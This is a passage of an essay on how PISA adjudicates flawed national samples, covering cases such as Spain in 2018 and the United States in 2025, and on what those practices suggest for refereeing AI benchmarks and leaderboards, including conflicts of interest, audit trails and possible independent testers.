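The reviewers can also find problems that response rates don't reveal. In November 2019 the OECD announced that it would withhold Spain's 2018 reading scores. In one part of the test, students had to decide quickly whether simple sentences made sense, and some Spanish students had raced through it, giving the same answer every time. Careless answers normally lower a score, so the scores had not been inflated. The OECD released them in July 2020 with an explanation. The reviewers could see that students had rushed only because the computers had recorded how long each answer took.

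Sometimes a sanction needs to cover only some of a country's results. In Viet Nam in 2022, 35 of the 87 reading items did not fit the international scale, and the OECD attached a note to the reading result alone. Jordan had moved from paper to computers, and the reviewers advised against comparing its science or reading results with earlier rounds but allowed the comparison in mathematics.

The contractors can be at fault too. In 2022 their server was overloaded, and some students in Iceland and Norway who used Chromebooks had trouble moving through the test. About 17% of Iceland's sample took the test on Chromebooks before the contractors fixed the problem. The contractors also analyzed the damage. The Adjudication Group accepted the data but noted that the trouble might have reduced students' motivation.

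### The American result in 2025

After the pandemic, the OECD promised that its data files for 2025 would again include only data that fully met the adjudication criteria, but the 2025 report includes six countries with warnings. This doesn't necessarily break the promise, because the promise concerned the data files and reviewers can accept data with a warning. Still, the OECD did not return to removal as its usual response to a bad sample once the emergency ended.

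The United States is the hardest case. According to the OECD's country note, it missed the standards for school participation, student participation and exclusions. Its sample of 4,625 students in 144 schools was also below the 2025 standards' general minimum of 6,300 students and 150 schools.

The OECD calculated that, in the most extreme cases, the missing schools could have shifted the results by about 15.4% of a standard deviation in either direction, and the missing students by about 15.9%. If a standard deviation is 100 points, those shifts are about 15 and 16 points. The missing students alone would then mean that the true American science score could be anywhere from 486 to 518, compared with the reported 502. If both problems had inflated the score as much as possible, the true score would be about 471, below the OECD average of 482.

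Such extremes are unlikely, but the range of ranks from 8th to 21st does not account for them. That range comes from the OECD's ordinary comparisons and reflects only the usual statistical uncertainty. The OECD could not say which direction of bias was more likely. Chalkbeat reports that only Albania received a warning of similar uncertainty.

More than 40% of the American students who took the test also never got the questionnaire about their background. Decisions by individual states caused about half of these gaps. The rest had causes probably unrelated to the students, such as a national suspension of the questionnaire early in the testing period. The education department acknowledged a month-long pause in PISA work in spring 2025, when the government was cutting staff and contracts at the department's research arm. Officials did not tell Chalkbeat whether the cuts had caused the gaps.

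The OECD left the questionnaire results out of its American country note but published the test scores. Publishing the scores seems defensible, since a score with a known range of error is more useful than no score. It would be even more useful if the range appeared next to it.

### Do warnings reach the people who use the scores?

An asterisk doesn't show whether a score is too high or by how much, and politicians can easily leave it out. Schools Week's *PISA 2022* reports that England's mathematics and reading scores that year could have been 7 or 8 points too high, because higher-performing pupils were more likely to take part. The education secretary, Gillian Keegan, still called the results a testament to teachers and to the government's "unrelenting drive to raise school standards".

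Part of that claim holds after the correction. England scored 492 in mathematics, and subtracting 8 points leaves 484, still well above the OECD average of 472. England's rise to 11th place is less certain. Schools Week points out that the lower score would put England among countries that officially scored significantly below it, though some of those countries' scores may also be inflated.

New Zealand's education ministry handled its warning better, giving the public the direction, rough size and cause of the possible error. RNZ (2023) reported on the problem more than a month before the results came out, and the NZ Herald quotes an explanation that the scores might be about 10 points too high because students who were often absent from school had been less likely to take the test.

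New Zealand's results carried a warning again in 2025. The first two paragraphs of the minister's press release, *Results stabilise but more work to do* (Stanford, 2026), list the country's ranks in three subjects and call the results broadly similar to those of 2022, but do not mention the warning.

A warning can also be missing because the reviewers decided it wasn't needed. In 2018, 72% of the originally selected schools in England and 66% in Northern Ireland took part, so both had to submit bias analyses. Official reports gave only the conclusion that the samples were sound. Jerrim, writing for FFT Education Datalab, had to use freedom of information law to get the analyses. They showed that participation was lower among schools with weaker past results in England and among non-selective schools in Northern Ireland.

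Nobody had carried out a bias analysis for Wales. In Wales's PISA sample, 31% of pupils had failed to get at least a grade C in the national mathematics exam, compared with 41% of all pupils there, according to Jerrim's other post for FFT Education Datalab. He estimated a larger error for Wales than for England. He also asked the UK's statistics regulator to investigate why the analyses had stayed private. That investigation would have been an outside check on the OECD's referees.

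PISA's rule against test preparation appears to have even less visible effect. The 2025 standards call it "inappropriate to offer formal training sessions" to participating students to raise PISA scores, and they count practice tests and drills as training. The kind of help Malaysia gave its sampled students in 2015 would break this rule. The Philippine plan to put PISA-like questions into ordinary science lessons for 1.6 million students is harder to classify, because most of those students would never take the test. All six countries with general warnings in 2025 had missed sampling standards, and response rates don't reveal coaching.

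### When the ranked pay for the ranking

The governments that PISA ranks also pay for it, and they have to approve the release of their own data to other participants. The OECD acknowledges that PISA's Governing Board steered the 2025 report and that countries commented on drafts. The board's full members are the 38 OECD countries, Brazil and Thailand, so more than half of the 91 participants in 2025 were not full members.

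The evidence that the OECD goes easy on its largest members is mixed. The American result in 2025 fits that view, but the removal of the United Kingdom in 2003 does not, and there is no evidence that anyone pressured the reviewers. Governments also have opposing interests, because each would like leniency for itself but none benefits when a rival's score is too high.

That may be why the board is considering stricter rules. The draft for 2029 would raise the minimum student participation rate from 80% to 85% and the minimum number of schools from 150 to 170. It would also write the duty to submit bias analyses into the standards. But governments would still be judging one another, because the Governing Board would decide any disagreement between a country and the OECD about that country's data.

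Arena has a similar conflict of interest. It ranks models for the public and sells evaluations to the companies that make them. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, nearly twice as much as ten months earlier. The OECD could carry on without one country's contribution, but only a few companies train leading models, so Arena has more reason to worry about offending a single customer. This doesn't show that Arena favours anyone, and a reputation for favouritism would damage its business. But readers have to rely on that incentive to keep Arena fair, because no outside group reviews its decisions before it publishes them.

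The FrontierMath benchmark shows how a conflict of interest can arise even at a non-profit research group. Epoch AI built it from difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owns the core set of 300 problems, and could see most of the solutions. The public learned of OpenAI's support in December 2024, when the company announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the work.

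Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that OpenAI would not get the solutions to a separate set of about 50 problems.

A held-back set of 50 problems can expose only large-scale cheating. If a model solves about 25% of the problems overall, the gap between its scores on the 250 shared problems and the 50 held-back ones would have to reach about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. The set is still a much better safeguard than the verbal agreement alone.

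PISA faces the same risk because countries translate the test, so their staff see the items before students do. Its standards limit access to approved project staff and require formal confidentiality arrangements for all of them. A developer-funded benchmark could copy this by putting the agreement in writing, publishing it with the first score and listing who has seen the solutions.

### Who could apply PISA's rules to AI?

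Some of PISA's rules would need no new institution. The table lists six, with the people best placed to apply each one.

| Rule | Who could apply it | What would get in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register each entry before its first score | A leaderboard that runs the tests itself, such as Arena | Developers can run public benchmarks privately |
| No withdrawal of scores | The same operator, as a condition of entry | Developers could take experimental models to a more lenient leaderboard |
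| A stated limit on dropped tasks | The benchmark's makers and independent testers | Some tasks don't run on every tester's computers |
| Visible warnings | Anyone who publishes a ranking | Warnings make a ranking less attractive, and other sites may copy the score without them |
| An independent referee | A public body or a group of testers | Nobody has the money, the access and every developer's trust |
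| Removal | The leaderboard's operator | A table without a famous model attracts fewer readers |

Registration would be most useful on leaderboards that allow hidden entries. A developer would state the model's version, its settings and how many variants it planned to test, and the operator would publish this with the final score. The operator couldn't tell from registration how often a developer had run a public benchmark on its own computers. To count every attempt, the tester would have to keep the tasks secret and run all the tests itself.

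An AI leaderboard would need a stricter withdrawal deadline than PISA's. A government must decide whether to withdraw before it sees other countries' data, but a developer can look up its rivals' scores at any time, so it would have to decide before seeing its own first score. On Arena, banning developers from withdrawing hidden variants could discourage useful experiments, so a fair compromise might be to publish the withdrawn scores without the models' names.

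A 5% limit on dropped tasks, like PISA's limit on excluded students, isn't enough on its own. OpenAI's shortened version of SWE-bench Verified was within that limit, but it could still have raised a model's score from 80% to almost 84% if the model had failed every dropped task. The leaderboard's operator should also require every ranked model to be tested on the same tasks, a rule that PISA can't impose because countries have different students.

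Removing a score works better when nobody else can reproduce the leaderboard. Arena can take down a score based on its users' votes, and the developer can't collect the same votes elsewhere. But if the maker of a public programming benchmark removed a result, the developer could still publish it in the launch announcement.

### Five possible referees

Arena could start enforcing rules immediately, because it sees every hidden entry, controls the terms of entry and already removes scores when a released model differs from the tested one. But it isn't independent of its customers. An outside panel that could see all entries and attach warnings would help, provided Arena couldn't dismiss its members for decisions it disliked.

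MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, runs MLPerf, a benchmark that measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies that enter MLPerf review one another's submissions before publication. They may find more problems than a neutral official would, because they know how results can be manipulated and have a reason to object when rivals do it. But speed is easier to define than reasoning or honesty, and a consortium whose members write the rules may avoid rules that would embarrass them all. Small developers that can't spare staff for the reviews would also have less say.

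NIST, the American standards agency, has long tested face-recognition software. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on images the developers never see. It also limits how often a developer may submit, which reduces the advantage of trying many versions. Of the five candidates, NIST has the most experience with this kind of independent testing.

Face-recognition companies want NIST's results because customers ask for them. The developers of general-purpose models cooperate with NIST voluntarily and may not want to hand over their most valuable product. Chinese developers might not trust an American agency to rank them against American companies. A public tester also depends on its government's budget and priorities, as the pause in American PISA work in 2025 shows.

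The UK AI Security Institute has tested many leading models, including for dangerous abilities that an ordinary leaderboard could not safely explore. It also relies mostly on developers' agreement for early access. If it published a league table that a company disliked, the company could refuse to cooperate next time, and the institute might lose the chance to find a serious danger before release. It would be better suited to advising on how to run safety tests than to judging public rankings.

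The European Commission is the only candidate that can require access to models. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, either itself or through independent experts, and it can fine a provider that refuses. But these powers are meant for checking compliance with the law and investigating serious risks, not for policing every commercial leaderboard. The Commission may also have to keep companies' confidential information out of its findings. It could still discover that a developer's published safety score came from a different version of the model.

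None of the five combines Arena's access to the entries, NIST's independence from developers and the Commission's legal power. For capability rankings, the most realistic option is an operator that keeps full records and lets outsiders inspect them. The case for compulsory access is stronger for safety claims that affect the public.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

A proposal from November 2026 would require any leaderboard to have audit trails, which are records that let an outsider reconstruct how a result came about. For an AI score, the audit trail would need to include the exact model and settings, every attempt, the tasks left out, the model's answers and any later change to the scoring.

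A full, shared log would reduce the need for a referee whom everyone trusts. If OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a score, both could point to the same log. Outsiders would also have known from the start how many Llama 4 versions Meta had tried on Arena.

An audit trail's main weakness is that it can look complete when it isn't. A developer could try 20 versions privately, then create a perfect record of the best one. The operator could also alter its log after a complaint. Publishing a short digital fingerprint of the log each day would make such changes detectable, because anyone who later received the full log could recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matched. This would also work for secret tasks, since the fingerprint doesn't reveal them.

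Auditors wouldn't have to check every entry. If 5% of a large leaderboard's entries broke a rule, a random check of 20 entries would find at least one of them 64% of the time, and a check of 59 would do so 95% of the time. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes any violation in the entries checked. Developers couldn't know in advance which entries the auditor would pick.

### Could a referee keep up?

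PISA's review is too slow to copy for AI models. Most countries held the latest test in spring 2025, the Adjudication Group met in February 2026, and the results appeared that September. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. A review that took as long as PISA's would usually finish after most customers had stopped using the model.

An AI referee could instead check a few things before publication, such as the model's identity and the tasks it was given, and check the rest later. Every new score would be labeled "preliminary" until someone had examined the record. Arena already uses this label for some models, but it would need to apply it to all new entries and state what has to happen before the label is removed.

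Rerunning a benchmark is fairly cheap. Artificial Analysis recorded a cost of $3.76 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting, so 500 tasks would cost about $1,900. Expert judgement costs more. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for broken tasks, five engineers reviewed each suspicious one. A referee should probably spend most of its money on checking the tasks once and much less on rerunning every model.

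A harder problem is that AI developers don't have to accept anyone's rules. Governments created PISA together, and it gives them a comparison with other countries that they can't easily produce alone. An AI company can choose among dozens of benchmarks. If one operator becomes strict, the company can advertise its results from another, and the strict operator's leaderboard might become less popular as a result.

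Large customers could change this without waiting for all developers to agree. A health service that wants to buy an AI system could consider only scores with a complete audit trail, checked by someone the developer doesn't pay. Developers could refuse, but they would lose the contract.
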